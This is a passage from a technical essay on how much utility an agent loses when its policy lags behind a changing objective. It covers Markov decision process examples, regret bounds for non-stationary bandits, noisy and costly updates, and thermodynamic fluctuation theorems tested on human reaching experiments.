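Suppose the right goal's value alternates between 0.50 and 0.55 from one episode to the next, and the two goals' values always add up to 1. The better end alternates too, and the agent always heads for the end that was better in the previous episode. It loses 0.031 per episode on average, which adds up to 3.1 over 100 changes, about five times the loss from moving the goal all the way across once. If the changes were half as large and there were twice as many, the agent would still lose 3.1, provided the better end still changed each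 time.

Reversals do less harm when the objective takes many small steps in one direction before turning back, because the 1/N ceiling then applies to each sweep separately.

### If the objective changes in mid-episode

Now the goal moves from the left end to the right just as the agent sets off. An agent that notices at once turns right and gets a value of 0.590. A lagging agent keeps going left, then has to walk back over every square it crossed before it can make progress.

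| Lagging steps | Total steps to the new goal | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.590 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.387 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.314 |
| 4 | never | 0 |

Each of the first three lagging steps adds two steps to the journey, which multiplies the value by 0.9² = 0.81. If the agent had stood still for one step instead, the value would have been 0.531. The first lagging step therefore reduces the value by 0.059 through delay and by another 0.053 because it moves the agent further away.

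The same calculation works for any Markov decision process. Let V(s) be the best value the agent can get from state s under the new rewards, and let Q(s, a) be the value if it takes action a first and acts in the best way after that. An agent that lags for k steps and then updates fully loses

Σ γᵗ E[ V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t) ], summed from t = 0 to k − 1

For a single choice, the difference between V and Q is a difference in immediate utility. When actions have lasting consequences, it also includes the value of the state the action leaves the agent in.

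### States that the agent cannot leave

The fourth lagging step takes the agent to the left end, where the episode ends with no reward. If the agent could turn around there, it would still get 0.254. The timing of the change matters as much as the length of the lag. If the goal moves when the agent is one square from the left end, updating at once is worth 0.430, but a single lagging step reduces that to zero.

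The loss from a single step can even be as large as the general bound allows. Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms and can never leave. Both rooms used to give the same reward per step, but now one gives ε less and the other ε more. If the agent enters the wrong room, it gets 2ε less at every step from then on, for a total loss of 2ε/(1 − γ). If it could change rooms freely, one wrong choice would lose only 2ε, a tenth as much at γ = 0.9 and a hundredth as much at γ = 0.99.

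A gradual change can also be worse than an abrupt one. Suppose a fifth of the goal's reward moves from the left end to the right at each step, starting with the agent's first. The agent chooses each step as if the previous step's rewards would last. Going left keeps looking worthwhile because the agent is getting closer to that end, but it arrives just as the last fifth of the reward disappears, so it gets nothing. If all the reward had moved at the first step, the agent would have turned round after one square and got 0.478.

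Removing the lag would only partly solve this problem. An agent that always knew the current rewards would turn around one square from the left end and get 0.314. To get the full 0.590, it would have to anticipate that the rewards would keep changing.

### Mixing time

Most guarantees for decision processes with changing rewards concern agents that act continuously instead of in separate episodes. In *Online Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) let the rewards change in any way after every step, while the transition probabilities stay fixed. The agent knows these probabilities but sees each reward function only after it has acted. The paper compares the agent's undiscounted average reward with that of the best single policy it could have followed throughout.

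Their main assumption is that the effect of the agent's starting state fades at some minimum rate, whatever policy it follows. If two agents follow the same policy from different starting states, the difference between their probability distributions over states is multiplied by at most e^(−1/τ) at each step, where τ is a constant called the mixing time. After τ steps, at most 37% of the difference remains.

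The mixing time also determines how long a change of policy takes to have its full effect. In the long run, each policy leads to its own distribution over states. An agent that has just switched policies is still in a state its old policies led it to, so its states lag behind its policy, just as its policy lags behind the objective.

If the policy changes by δ per step, its long-run distribution can shift by about τδ per step. The actual distribution trails the long-run one by about τ steps, so the gap between them can be around τ²δ. The agent has to change its policy slowly to keep this gap small. In the algorithm by Even-Dar and colleagues, the policy in any state changes at step t by at most √(log A / t), where A is the number of actions. One way to keep the changes small is to multiply each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's latest value, much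 like a soft-max update with very low precision.

If rewards are between 0 and 1, the agent's average reward over T steps falls short of the best fixed policy's by at most

4τ² √(log A / T) + √(3τ log A / T) + 4τ/T

The τ² term accounts for the lag in the states. With two actions and a mixing time of 10, the bound on the shortfall is 0.34 per step after a million steps, and nearly all of it comes from this term. This is a worst-case figure, so the actual shortfall may be much smaller. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, and it goes to zero as T grows.

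In *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, Yu, Mannor and Shimkin (2009) have the agent keep each policy for a whole phase, which is long enough for the states to settle but short enough for the agent to keep adapting. The phases lengthen so slowly that even the thousandth lasts at most ten steps. Changing policy only between phases saves computation, but the guaranteed limit on the shortfall then shrinks at a rate close to T^(−1/4), instead of T^(−1/2). *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach for Online Expert Selection in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) uses a similar method for an agent that switches between ready-made policies, keeping each one until the effects of the previous one have died out.

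*Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu, 2019) works directly with the share of time the agent spends on each combination of state and action, and adds a term that discourages sudden changes in these shares. Apart from logarithmic factors, this reduces the bound's dependence on the mixing time from τ² to √τ, so slow mixing need not be as harmful as the earlier formula suggests.

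### What these guarantees leave out

The mixing condition rules out the two rooms that the agent cannot leave, because agents that start in different rooms never reach the same distribution over states. It even rules out a version of the corridor in which the agent can stay at either end or walk away again, because under the policy of walking to the nearest end and staying there, the agent's final position depends on where it started. Even-Dar and colleagues suggest that when some policies mix too slowly, the agent could aim to match only those that mix within a chosen time.

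The rewards also must not react to what the agent does. Yu and colleagues describe an environment that always puts the reward on the side the agent did not choose. The agent earns nothing, but a fixed choice would have done well on the same sequence of rewards, so the agent's average regret never vanishes. Rivera Cardoso and colleagues write that an adversary may choose the rewards in response to the agent's past moves. Their guarantee cannot hold against every such adversary, however, because the example from Yu and colleagues meets the guarantee's mixing condition.

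The main limitation for measuring the loss from lag is that the agent is compared with a single fixed policy. Suppose the agent collects a reward of 1 for every step it stays at the goal, and the goal moves to the other end halfway through a long run. The best fixed policy collects only about half of the available reward, so an agent could match it and still lose about half of what an up-to-date policy would have earned.

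Some work compares the agent with policies that can change over time, which is a more demanding standard. Yu and colleagues also present an algorithm that competes with policies that change occasionally. Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018), in *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards and Transitions*, compare their agent with the best policy that may change over time, and let the transition probabilities change as well as the rewards. Their agent learns only from a window of recent experience. *Dynamic Regret Of Online Markov Decision Processes* gives bounds on dynamic regret that depend on how much the environment changes, and tighter bounds when the agent can predict the changes.

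## When is a slow or late update the better choice?

In the corridor where the better end kept alternating, the lagging agent lost 0.031 per episode because it always headed for the end that had been better the time before. An agent that always went left would have lost only 0.015. Updating quickly can also be a mistake when the agent gets only noisy information about its new objective, or when each change of policy loses a fixed amount of utility.

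### When the next objective is unlike the last

Grau-Moya and colleagues concede that an agent gains nothing by adapting to arbitrary changes if it acts first and adapts afterwards. They refer to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. This difficulty doesn't arise in physics, because a physical system relaxes continuously and has no single moment at which it acts.

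When the target moves, updating fully is better than never updating only if the next objective resembles the last closely enough. Suppose the target varies around a fixed centre with variance 1, its positions in successive periods have correlation ρ, and the loss is again the squared distance between the target and the mean of the agent's policy. An agent that always moves to the target's last position loses 2(1 − ρ) per period on average, while one that stays at the centre loses 1. Updating fully is therefore better only if ρ is above one half.

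| Correlation ρ | Always move to the last position | Stay at the centre | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The best compromise is to go a fraction ρ of the way from the centre to the target's last position, which loses 1 − ρ². This is hardly better than updating fully when ρ is 0.9, and it means ignoring the target's movements when ρ is 0. The agent has to know the centre and the correlation ρ, which it can only learn by watching the target for a while.

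A steady change in one direction, as in the N-step model, is close to the best case for updating. Unless otherwise noted, the rest of this section still assumes this kind of change and covers other reasons to update slowly.

### Learning the objective from noisy observations

So far, the agent has seen each new objective late but exactly. A shopkeeper who wants to know how demand has changed sees only daily sales, which also vary by chance. To model this, suppose the target moves by δ per period, and the agent observes the target's position in each period with an independent random error of variance s². The agent sets the mean of its policy to the average of its last w observations.

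Averaging reduces the random error to s²/w. But the observations are (w + 1)/2 periods old on average, so the agent trails the target by about δw/2. Squaring that distance and adding the random error gives a loss per period of about

s²/w + δ²w²/4

A longer window makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window,

w = (2s²/δ²)^(1/3)

and a loss of 3s²/(2w), or about 1.19 s^(4/3) δ^(2/3). At this point, random error accounts for two thirds of the loss and old data for the other third.

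With s = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a window of 5.8 observations. An exact calculation gives six, with a loss of 0.29 per period. An agent that used only the latest observation would lose 1.01, mostly because of the noise in that observation. One that averaged the last 50 would lose 6.5, because most of its data would be out of date.

An agent that closes a fraction a of the apparent gap each period can do equally well. Its loss is as²/(2 − a) + δ²/a², which here has a minimum of 0.29 at a = 0.31. Closing the whole gap every period would more than triple that loss, so the slower correction is better.

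More data per period would let the agent adapt faster. With eight observations per period instead of one, the best window shrinks from six periods to three, and the loss falls from 0.29 to 0.08. The agent should also average less when data arrive late, because it is already far behind, but the loss is higher. If each observation arrives five periods late, the best window is four observations and the loss is 0.81.

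Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Delayed Feedback*, analyse a learner whose feedback is both noisy and delayed. The learner tries to keep its average loss in the worst outcomes low. It estimates that average from batches of sampled losses, each of which arrives after a random delay. If nothing arrives in a period, it leaves its decision unchanged. Larger batches or shorter delays lower the guaranteed limit on its total loss.

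### Why a slower change can lose more in total

If a change of size Δ takes N periods, the drift δ is Δ/N. Multiplying the loss per period by N gives a total of about

1.19 s^(4/3) Δ^(2/3) N^(1/3)

The total now grows as the change becomes slower, which is the reverse of the 1/N law. The table gives the losses while the target moves 10 units, with s = 1.

| Periods the change takes | Best window | Loss per period | Total loss | Total without noise |
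|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 101 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.289 | 29 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 0.057 | 57 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 126 | 0.012 | 120 | 0.01 |

Without noise, the agent loses δ² per period. Making the change ten times slower divides this by 100 but takes only ten times as many periods, so the total loss falls. With noise, the agent loses 3s²/(2w) per period, or about 1.5s² over each stretch of w periods, however long the window w is. A change that is ten times slower allows a window only about 4.6 times as long, so the change takes more of these stretches and the total loss rises.

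The loss per period still falls, so a slow change is better for an agent that cares about its average performance. The total loss also falls at first, and is lowest when the change takes about Δ/s periods, which is ten in this example. Most of the loss comes from lag when the change is faster than that, and from noise when it is slower.

These totals leave out the loss after the target stops moving. A fairer comparison counts the loss over 10,000 periods in every case. An agent that notices a sudden jump of 10 units loses 100 at once, then another 9.8 over the remaining periods as it averages everything it has seen since the jump. Its total loss is about 110, slightly less than the 120 it would lose if the target drifted the whole time. With a change lasting ten periods, it would lose only about 30.

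The agent must be able to tell that a jump has happened, which is easy when the jump is ten times the typical error. If it can't, and must use the same window throughout, its best choice is a window of 17 observations, which gives a loss of about 1,200. A longer window reduces noise in the thousands of periods when nothing changes, but it also keeps the agent off target for longer after the jump.

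Baby and Wang (2019), in *Online Forecasting of Total-Variation-bounded Sequences*, study the same problem for a target that may move in any way, as long as its movements add up to at most C. They prove that the worst-case total over N periods is of the order of

N^(1/3) C^(2/3) s^(4/3) + C² + s²

apart from a logarithmic factor. The first term has the same form as the total for steady drift. The C² term would remain even without noise, because no forecaster can know about a jump before it happens.

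Baby and Wang also prove that moving averages with a fixed window cannot achieve this rate against every such target. The worst-case loss of these averages grows as √N. Baby and Wang's method achieves the best rate, apart from the logarithmic factor, by restarting its average when recent data show enough movement. But if the target drifts by at most a fixed amount each period, a well-chosen moving average is as good as any method, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

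An agent can do better if it knows the target is moving in a straight line at constant speed, because it can fit a line through all its observations and extrapolate one period ahead. After n observations, its expected loss is about 4s²/n, and old data adds no error. Over the 10,000-period drift in the table, this reduces the total loss from 120 to about 41. However, the agent overshoots if the target stops or turns back.

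### Rates for abrupt and gradual change

Researchers in online learning usually measure this kind of loss by dynamic regret, the total shortfall from the best policy for each period's objective. No agent can keep dynamic regret small if the objective can change without limit, so *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) introduced a variation budget V, which limits the sum of all the changes in the objective from one period to the next. That sum can come from one large change or many small ones.

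Many of the published rates are for bandit problems, in which the agent picks one of several actions each period and sees only a noisy reward for that action. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Suk, 2024) compares the best worst-case rates for different limits on change. The last column gives their size for a million periods without constants and logarithms, so only the ratios between rows are informative.

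| Limit on the change | Growth of dynamic regret over T periods | Size for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | √T | 1,000 |
| L abrupt switches | √(LT) | 1,000 for L = 1 |
| Total variation V | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 10,000 for V = 1 |
| Drift of at most δ per period | δ^(1/3) T | 10,000 for δ = 0.000001 |
| Smooth drift | T^(3/5) | 4,000 |

The powers of T are higher than in the moving-target example because a bandit's loss is proportional to its error rather than to the error squared. The best window leaves an error of about δ^(1/3) in both cases, so the loss per period is about δ^(1/3) for the bandit and δ^(2/3) for the moving-target agent.

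A single switch that changes the rewards by 1 uses the same budget as a million changes of a millionth each. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) also uses one budget to cover both rare regime shifts and small changes in every period. The budget alone doesn't determine how hard the agent's problem is, because over a million periods the many small changes are, in the worst case, about ten times as harmful as the single switch.

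*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) sketches how the worst case arises. An opponent divides the million periods into 100 blocks of 10,000 and chooses afresh at the start of each block which action is better. The difference is only about 0.01, and the agent needs roughly 10,000 noisy observations to detect it. By then the block is over, and the agent has lost about 100. Over all 100 blocks it loses about 10,000, although the opponent has used a budget of only about 1.

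The opponent in this construction changes the rewards in jumps, but Jia, Xie and colleagues (2023) show in *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* that the worst case still grows as T^(2/3) without jumps, if rewards can change only at a limited speed but can reverse direction at any moment. Also limiting how fast that speed can change reduces the rate to T^(3/5). They conjectured that smoother changes would bring the rate closer and closer to √T, the rate for an objective that never changes. Suk proved this, although the constant in front of the rate grows as the assumed smoothness increases.

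These rates are guarantees against the least favourable objective of each kind. They don't predict losses in ordinary cases, where nobody chooses the changes to exploit the agent's uncertainty. The table also doesn't show that gradual change is generally worse than abrupt change, because the worst case for a given budget combines small changes with reversals timed to do the most harm, and a planned transition would normally have no such reversals.

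### Choosing how much to forget

The best window depends on how fast the objective changes, which the agent often doesn't know in advance. Gajane and colleagues bound the regret of an agent that learns in a Markov decision process from a sliding window of fixed length W. If the environment changes abruptly l times in T steps, the bound is 2lW plus a term proportional to T/√W. The first term arises because each change can spoil up to two of the agent's planning episodes, each at most W steps long. The W that minimizes the bound is proportional to (T/l)^(2/3), and the bound then grows as l^(1/3)T^(2/3).

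For bandits with few switches, the √(LT) rate in the table is better than this. An agent can achieve it by detecting the switches instead of always discarding data at the same age. Suk credits Auer and colleagues (2018, 2019) and Chen and colleagues (2019) with the first methods that reach this rate without knowing the number of switches. Suk analyses a method that retests rejected actions at random times and restarts learning if the tests show that the old ranking no longer holds. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) similarly reaches the V^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate without knowing the budget.

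Another approach is to run several learners that forget at different speeds. Navsalkar, Zhou and Tzoumas (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics*, do this for a small drone that follows a moving target. A predictor that learns and forgets quickly helps with erratic or evasive targets, and one that learns slowly but in more detail helps with targets that move smoothly. The drone gives more weight to whichever has recently predicted better.

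The paper compares its method with three others on smooth, random and evasive targets. The second-best method varied by target, and its tracking error was about 3% to 35% higher than that of the paper's method. Averaged over all targets, each of the other methods had an error at least 38% higher. The other methods also differ in how they make predictions, so the speed of forgetting may explain only part of the gap.

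### If each update has a cost

Now suppose the agent sees the target exactly but incurs a cost c whenever it changes its policy, however small the change. A shop that has to reprint its price list is in this position. If the agent updates every h periods, it trails the target by δ, then 2δ, and so on up to hδ. Its average loss per period is

δ²(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6 + c/h

For long intervals, this is about δ²h²/3 + c/h, which is smallest when

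h = (3c/(2δ²))^(1/3)

With c = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 5.3, and the best whole number of periods is five.

| Periods between updates | Loss from lag | Cost of updating | Total per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1.44 | 0.05 | 1.49 |

An agent that updates every five periods loses less than a third as much as one that updates constantly. If it knows how fast the target is drifting, it can aim for the middle of the stretch the target will cover before the next update. It should then update every eight periods, and its loss falls to 0.18.

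Very small costs can justify waiting. At δ = 0.1, updating every other period is better than updating every period once c exceeds 0.03. The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made a similar argument in the 1980s about firms that are slow to change their prices and wages. A firm's profit is almost flat near the best price, so a small pricing error reduces it very little. They called this slow adjustment near-rational and showed that it can still have large effects on the whole economy.

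A fixed cost of c per update also reverses the 1/N law, for much the same reason that noise does. The agent loses about 1.5c in total in each interval between updates, and a slower change spans more intervals. If c is 1 and the target moves 10 units over 10,000 periods, the agent loses about 132. If the target moves all at once, the agent loses only 101, including the cost of one update.

The saving from waiting depends on each update having a fixed cost. If the cost is instead proportional to the distance the agent moves, updating five times as often means moving a fifth as far each time, so waiting saves nothing when the objective drifts steadily. With the KL penalty from the lag model, waiting increases the total cost, because one large update is penalized more than several small ones covering the same distance. Under that model, an agent therefore has no reason to postpone updates while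 the objective moves steadily in one direction.

Costs proportional to distance do matter when the objective goes back and forth, because an agent that waits may avoid movements it would soon have to reverse. Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret*, study an agent whose cost per unit of distance, λ, can change in every round. An investor's trading costs change in this way as markets become more or less liquid. The agent learns the next value of λ before it moves, and moves less when λ is high. Apart from logarithmic factors, its dynamic regret, including its movement costs, is at most of the order of

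√( (M² + MP)(T + Σλ) )

where P is the path-length of the sequence of actions it is compared with, and M is the largest distance of any of those actions from the origin. If λ averages 3, the bound is twice as high as it would be if movement were free.

Qiu and colleagues show that the same analysis covers delayed feedback. Late feedback describes how well the agent was doing at an earlier position, so it is less useful the further the agent has moved since. They therefore treat the number of missing pieces of feedback as a penalty on movement, and the total delay replaces Σλ in the bound. An agent with late feedback has a reason to move cautiously even if movement carries no penalty of its own. Wan and colleagues had obtained a similar dependence on total delay, but only when feedback arrives in the order the agent acted. Qiu and colleagues remove that condition.

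### Pausing when updates are free

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can benefit from pausing its policy updates even if they use no resources. Their agent forecasts how valuable each action will be at its next planning time. It then moves its policy one small step per period towards the best policy for that forecast. After some periods of updating, it holds its policy fixed until the next planning time.

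Pausing makes sense because the timing of the change is uncertain. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends one of two items to a user. The system predicts that the user's preference will switch but can't predict when. It will recommend the wrong item before the switch if it moves to the new one too fast, or after the switch if it moves too slowly.

They divide the agent's dynamic regret into update regret, which arises while the policy is changing, and hold regret, which arises while it is fixed. They derive an upper limit for each, and the sum has three parts:

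- The forecasting part depends on the total time between planning times, not on how the agent divides it.
- The optimisation part reflects how far the policy still is from the best one for the forecast. It is smallest when the agent never pauses.
- The non-stationarity part reflects changes in the environment. It is smallest when the agent pauses for some of the time.

If nothing changes, the third part is zero and the agent should keep updating. Otherwise, the best pause depends on how large the second and third parts are. Lee and colleagues assume that the environment's changes grow at most exponentially within each phase. They find that the pause should be longer when the environment is more uncertain during the updating phase than during the pause.

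Lee and colleagues calculate the non-stationarity part in a way that may make pausing look better than it is. For each period, they count all the change since the current phase began, and the count restarts when the agent switches from updating to holding. If the rewards change by 1 per period for six periods, the total is 15 for a single phase of updating but 6 for three periods of updating followed by three of holding. The total falls because there are two phases, whether or not holding helps the agent. Lee and colleagues call their solution "surrogate optimal" because it minimises an upper bound on regret, but an agent with a lower bound doesn't necessarily have lower regret.

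The first of the three test environments is a grid of 12 by 3 squares in which the goal switches to another corner after 10,000 steps. A standard learner that only reacted to past rewards did not find the best route again during the run. A learner that forecast future values found it shortly after step 15,000. This experiment shows the benefit of forecasting but doesn't test pausing.

In the other two environments, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, a simulated body has to move at a desired speed. That speed follows a sine wave from episode to episode, so the objective keeps reversing. Lee and colleagues varied the share of time the agent spent updating from 10% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. They ran each version with 36 combinations of learning settings and made forecasts 5 or 20 iterations ahead for HalfCheetah and 5 or 15 for Swimmer.

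The forecasting agent usually earned more than a standard one, and updating all the time did not always give the highest average reward. Comparing the forecasting agent with itself at different update shares is a fairer test of pausing, because the standard agent has neither forecasts nor pauses. The error bars cover half a standard deviation across the 36 combinations of settings, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the same agent repeated the task.

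## Do people lose utility in the way the theory predicts?

The lag model is hard to test on people because the loss is ΔF minus the utility a person gains, and ΔF depends on a policy the person has not adopted yet. Two results from physics help by describing how gains vary between runs, where a run is one pass through the whole change. An experimenter who has a utility function and an estimate of β can check both results from behaviour alone.

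### Jarzynski's equality

The first result follows from the formula ΔF = (1/β) log Z. Z is the average of exp(βΔU(x)) under the old policy, which is the one the lagging agent acts on. As Grau-Moya and Braun show, this means that

average of exp(β × utility gained) = exp(βΔF)

The physicist Christopher Jarzynski published the original version, about work done on physical systems, in 1997.

In the two-action example at β = 1, the gain is −2 in half the runs and 5 in the other half. The average of the exponentials of these gains is about 74.3, or e^4.31, which gives the correct ΔF although the average gain is only 1.5. Someone who knew β could therefore watch the agent lag and work out how much it might have gained, without seeing the new policy.

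If the change comes in several steps, the equality applies to the total gain over the run. With four steps, the average gain rises to 3.81, but the average of the exponentials is still 74.3.

In practice, a few very good runs can dominate the exponential average. Each action's share of the average equals that action's probability under the new policy, so b accounts for 99.9% of it in the example. This does no harm when the agent chooses b half the time. But the earlier agent that used to value a 3 units more than b chooses b in only 4.7% of runs. Its exponential average is 7.17, and b still supplies 98% of it. In 20 runs, there is a 38% chance that this agent never chooses b. The experimenter would then estimate ΔF at −2 instead of the true 1.97.

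### Crooks' theorem

Gavin Crooks's theorem, from 1999, concerns single runs. Suppose the experimenter replays the changes in the opposite order, starting with an agent that has fully adapted to the final objective. Then

probability of a run / probability of its reverse in the replay = exp(β × loss in that run)

where the loss in a run is ΔF minus the gain in that run.

In the example, the agent chooses *a* just before the change with probability 0.5, and if it does, it ends up 6.31 units below ΔF. In the replay, the agent starts out adapted to the new objective, so it chooses *a* just before the values return to normal with probability only 0.00091. The first probability is 549 times the second, or e^6.31 times. An agent that chooses *b* ends up 0.69 units above ΔF, and this run is about half as likely as its reverse.

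The average of the log-ratio over many runs is β times the average loss, so for a single step the theorem again gives an average loss of D(p₀‖p₁)/β. Without reference to utility, the loss also measures how different the process looks when replayed backwards. A process that loses nothing looks the same in both directions.

Physicists have confirmed both results in experiments on folding RNA molecules and small electronic circuits. Grau-Moya and colleagues also derived versions for agents that think before they act, where the gain is what remains after subtracting the penalty for changing policy.

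### What each result requires

Hack and colleagues (2022) work out when Jarzynski's equality holds for any agent whose next action depends only on its present action and the current objective. The agent must start fully adapted to the first objective. Under each later objective, it must be able to get from any action to any other eventually, and it must settle on the soft-max policy if that objective stays fixed. It doesn't have to reach that policy before the next change, so the equality holds however slowly the agent adapts.

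Crooks' theorem also needs detailed balance, which means that a settled agent moves from any action x to any action y as often as from y to x. A recording of its choices would therefore look the same forwards and backwards. Metropolis–Hastings sampling satisfies this condition. An agent that cycles through three equally good actions in a fixed order does not, because the reversed recording would show the opposite order. Jarzynski's equality can still apply to this agent because it uses each action a third of the time, as it should.

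Their version of the theorem also requires that nothing changes in the first step. To show why, they use an agent with three actions, A, B and C. Suppose it chooses them with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, and then the values of B and C are swapped. ΔF is zero, so a gain of zero should be equally likely in the forward run and the replay. In the forward run, the agent gains zero only if it chose A, which has a probability of 50%. In the replay, it always gains zero, because they define the replay as stopping before the values change back. An experimenter can avoid this problem by letting the agent settle before the first change.

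### Hysteresis

Crooks' theorem is closely related to hysteresis, in which behaviour depends on the direction a change came from. Grau-Moya and colleagues illustrate it with the simulated hand described earlier, at β = 22.5. In one version the target jumps from 0 to 1 at trial 40 of 80, and in the other it covers the same distance in 23 small steps.

Just after the target jumps from 0 to 1, the hand is still near 0. In the replay, which runs from trial 80 down to trial 0, the hand stays near 1 for some time after the target returns to 0. The two paths are therefore far apart around trial 40. With 23 steps, the paths are much more alike and the loss is smaller.

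At β = 22.5, the hand's settled position varies by about 0.15 around the target, so a jump of 1 is nearly seven times the usual scatter. The loss, counted once, is 1 unit, so by the theorem a typical run is e^22.5, or about 6 billion, times as likely as its reverse. If the hand caught up completely after each of 23 equal steps, the loss would be 1/23 of a unit and the ratio only 2.7. The simulated hand catches up more slowly, so its ratio would be higher.

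The same figures show that testing Jarzynski's equality on such a jump would be hopeless. ΔF is zero here, so the exponential average should be 1, but nearly all of it comes from the roughly one run in a hundred billion in which the hand happens to be near the target's new position before the target moves there. In any realistic sample the average would be close to zero, even though the equality holds exactly. Experiments on people therefore need small changes in the target's position.

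### A test with a rotated cursor

In *Thermodynamic fluctuation theorems govern human sensorimotor learning*, Hack, Lindig-Leon and colleagues (2023) tested both results on ten people. Each participant used a handle hidden from view to move a cursor to a target 15 cm away. The computer rotated the cursor's path relative to the hand's, so participants had to aim to one side to hit the target.

After 100 trials without rotation, each participant went through 20 cycles of 66 trials. In the forward half of a cycle, the rotation rose by 5° per trial to 20°, stayed there for five trials, fell through zero to −20°, stayed there for five trials, and returned to zero. The participant then had eight trials without rotation, followed by the same rotations in reverse order and eight more unrotated trials. Every run started and ended with no rotation, so ΔF was zero and the exponential average should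 have been 1.

The test also needs a utility function, which nobody can observe directly. Hack and colleagues assumed that the loss from aiming at angle x under rotation θ was

1 − exp(−(x − θ − b)²)

with angles in degrees. Here b is the participant's usual bias to one side, which they estimated from the first 100 trials along with the precision β. They chose this shape because earlier work had found that people treat small pointing errors roughly as a squared loss but care less and less about further increases in large ones.

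The function levels off quickly. The loss is 0.63 for an error of 1°, 0.98 for 2°, and almost exactly 1 for anything larger, so someone who trails the rotation by 5° loses about as much as someone who trails it by 20°. This fits the task, since the target allowed an error of at most 2°. But it means the test depends mainly on whether the participant was on target when the rotation changed, and hardly at all on how far behind they were.

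The participants showed hysteresis. At the same rotation, their average aim differed between the forward and backward halves, in the direction expected if they lagged. Hack and colleagues note that Turnham, Braun and Wolpert found similar hysteresis in 2012. The rotation changes also raised participants' errors more often than they lowered them, so people lost utility by lagging.

The numerical test of Jarzynski's equality was less conclusive. Hack and colleagues resampled each participant's 20 forward runs 1,000 times to get a confidence interval for the exponential average.

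| Participant | Interval | Contains 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 48.59 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.03 to 137.58 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.01 to 3.63 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.49 to 63.48 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.46 to 1.37 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.04 to 3.75 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.01 to 0.50 | No |
| 8 | 1.98 to 518,130 | No |
| 9 | 0.76 to 77.24 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.26 to 48,758 | Yes |

The predicted value lies inside eight of the ten intervals, but this is weak evidence for the theory because most of the intervals are very wide. Only participant 5's interval is narrow enough to rule out much. For comparison, a simulated agent that follows the theory, with β = 1 and the same number of cycles, had an interval from 0.48 to 1.64.

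The intervals are wide because a few good runs dominate the average. At a precision of 4, close to the participants' estimated values, one run in which the rotation changes happened to reduce the error by 3 units contributes e¹², or about 160,000. Such a run makes a participant's interval very wide. If a participant has no such run, the interval may be too low, because resampling draws only from the runs that were observed. This could explain Participant 7's interval, so even the exceptions aren't strong evidence against the theory.

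Hack and colleagues compared these results with two controls. In one, they replaced the loss function with one that made the target a bad place to aim, and only two participants' intervals then contained 1. In the other, they put each participant's responses in random order, and an average of 2.33 participants passed. So wide intervals alone don't guarantee success, and the order of people's responses matters. But neither control is a serious rival theory. Plain squared error, which many studies of movement use, would have been a more demanding comparison.

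Three participants made less than half of the adjustment the rotation required. Hack and colleagues kept them in the analysis as a contrast, to show that not all behaviour satisfies the predictions. Of these three, participant 8 has an interval that excludes 1, but participant 9 passed. Slow adaptation alone violates neither result, which also weakens the contrast.

The data for Crooks' theorem followed the predicted trend, and for several participants they were within or close to the 99% confidence limits over much of the range. However, the appendix to the preprint, *Thermodynamic fluctuation theorems govern human sensorimotor learning* (2022), reports that when every participant was assigned the same precision and no bias, the average gap between the measured and predicted log-ratios was 0.53 at β = 1 and 5.02 at β = 4. The predicted log-ratios are larger at β = 4, but the gap is also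 larger in proportion to them. People's runs were therefore more reversible than their precision in the first 100 trials would imply. Estimating a distribution from 20 runs involves smoothing, which flattens the relationship and may explain part of the discrepancy.

The appendix also lists three of the study's authors among the ten participants. All three passed the Jarzynski test, as did five of the other seven participants.

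The data directly support only one of the conditions behind Crooks' theorem, that participants start out adapted. In the unrotated trials between runs, participants aimed roughly as they had at the beginning. Hack and colleagues leave open whether human adaptation satisfies detailed balance. They also warn that a model without long-term memory can't describe people who get better at adapting with experience.

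The experiment had no abrupt condition. The rotation never changed by more than 5° from one trial to the next, so the results can't show whether people lose less when the same change comes in more steps.

### Abrupt and gradual rotations

Other researchers have compared gradual and sudden changes directly, though for different reasons. In *Adaptation to gradual as compared with sudden visuo-motor distortions*, Kagerer, Contreras-Vidal and Stelmach (1997) had one group practise with a 90° rotation throughout, while another worked up to it in steps of 10°. Once both groups faced the full 90°, the gradual group moved faster and more accurately. It also had larger aftereffects (errors in the opposite direction after the rotation is removed).

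In the lag model, once the agent has caught up, it makes no difference whether the change was gradual or abrupt. Kagerer and colleagues' abrupt group had evidently not caught up. Either it needed more practice or, contrary to the lag model, people who face a large change all at once settle on a worse policy.

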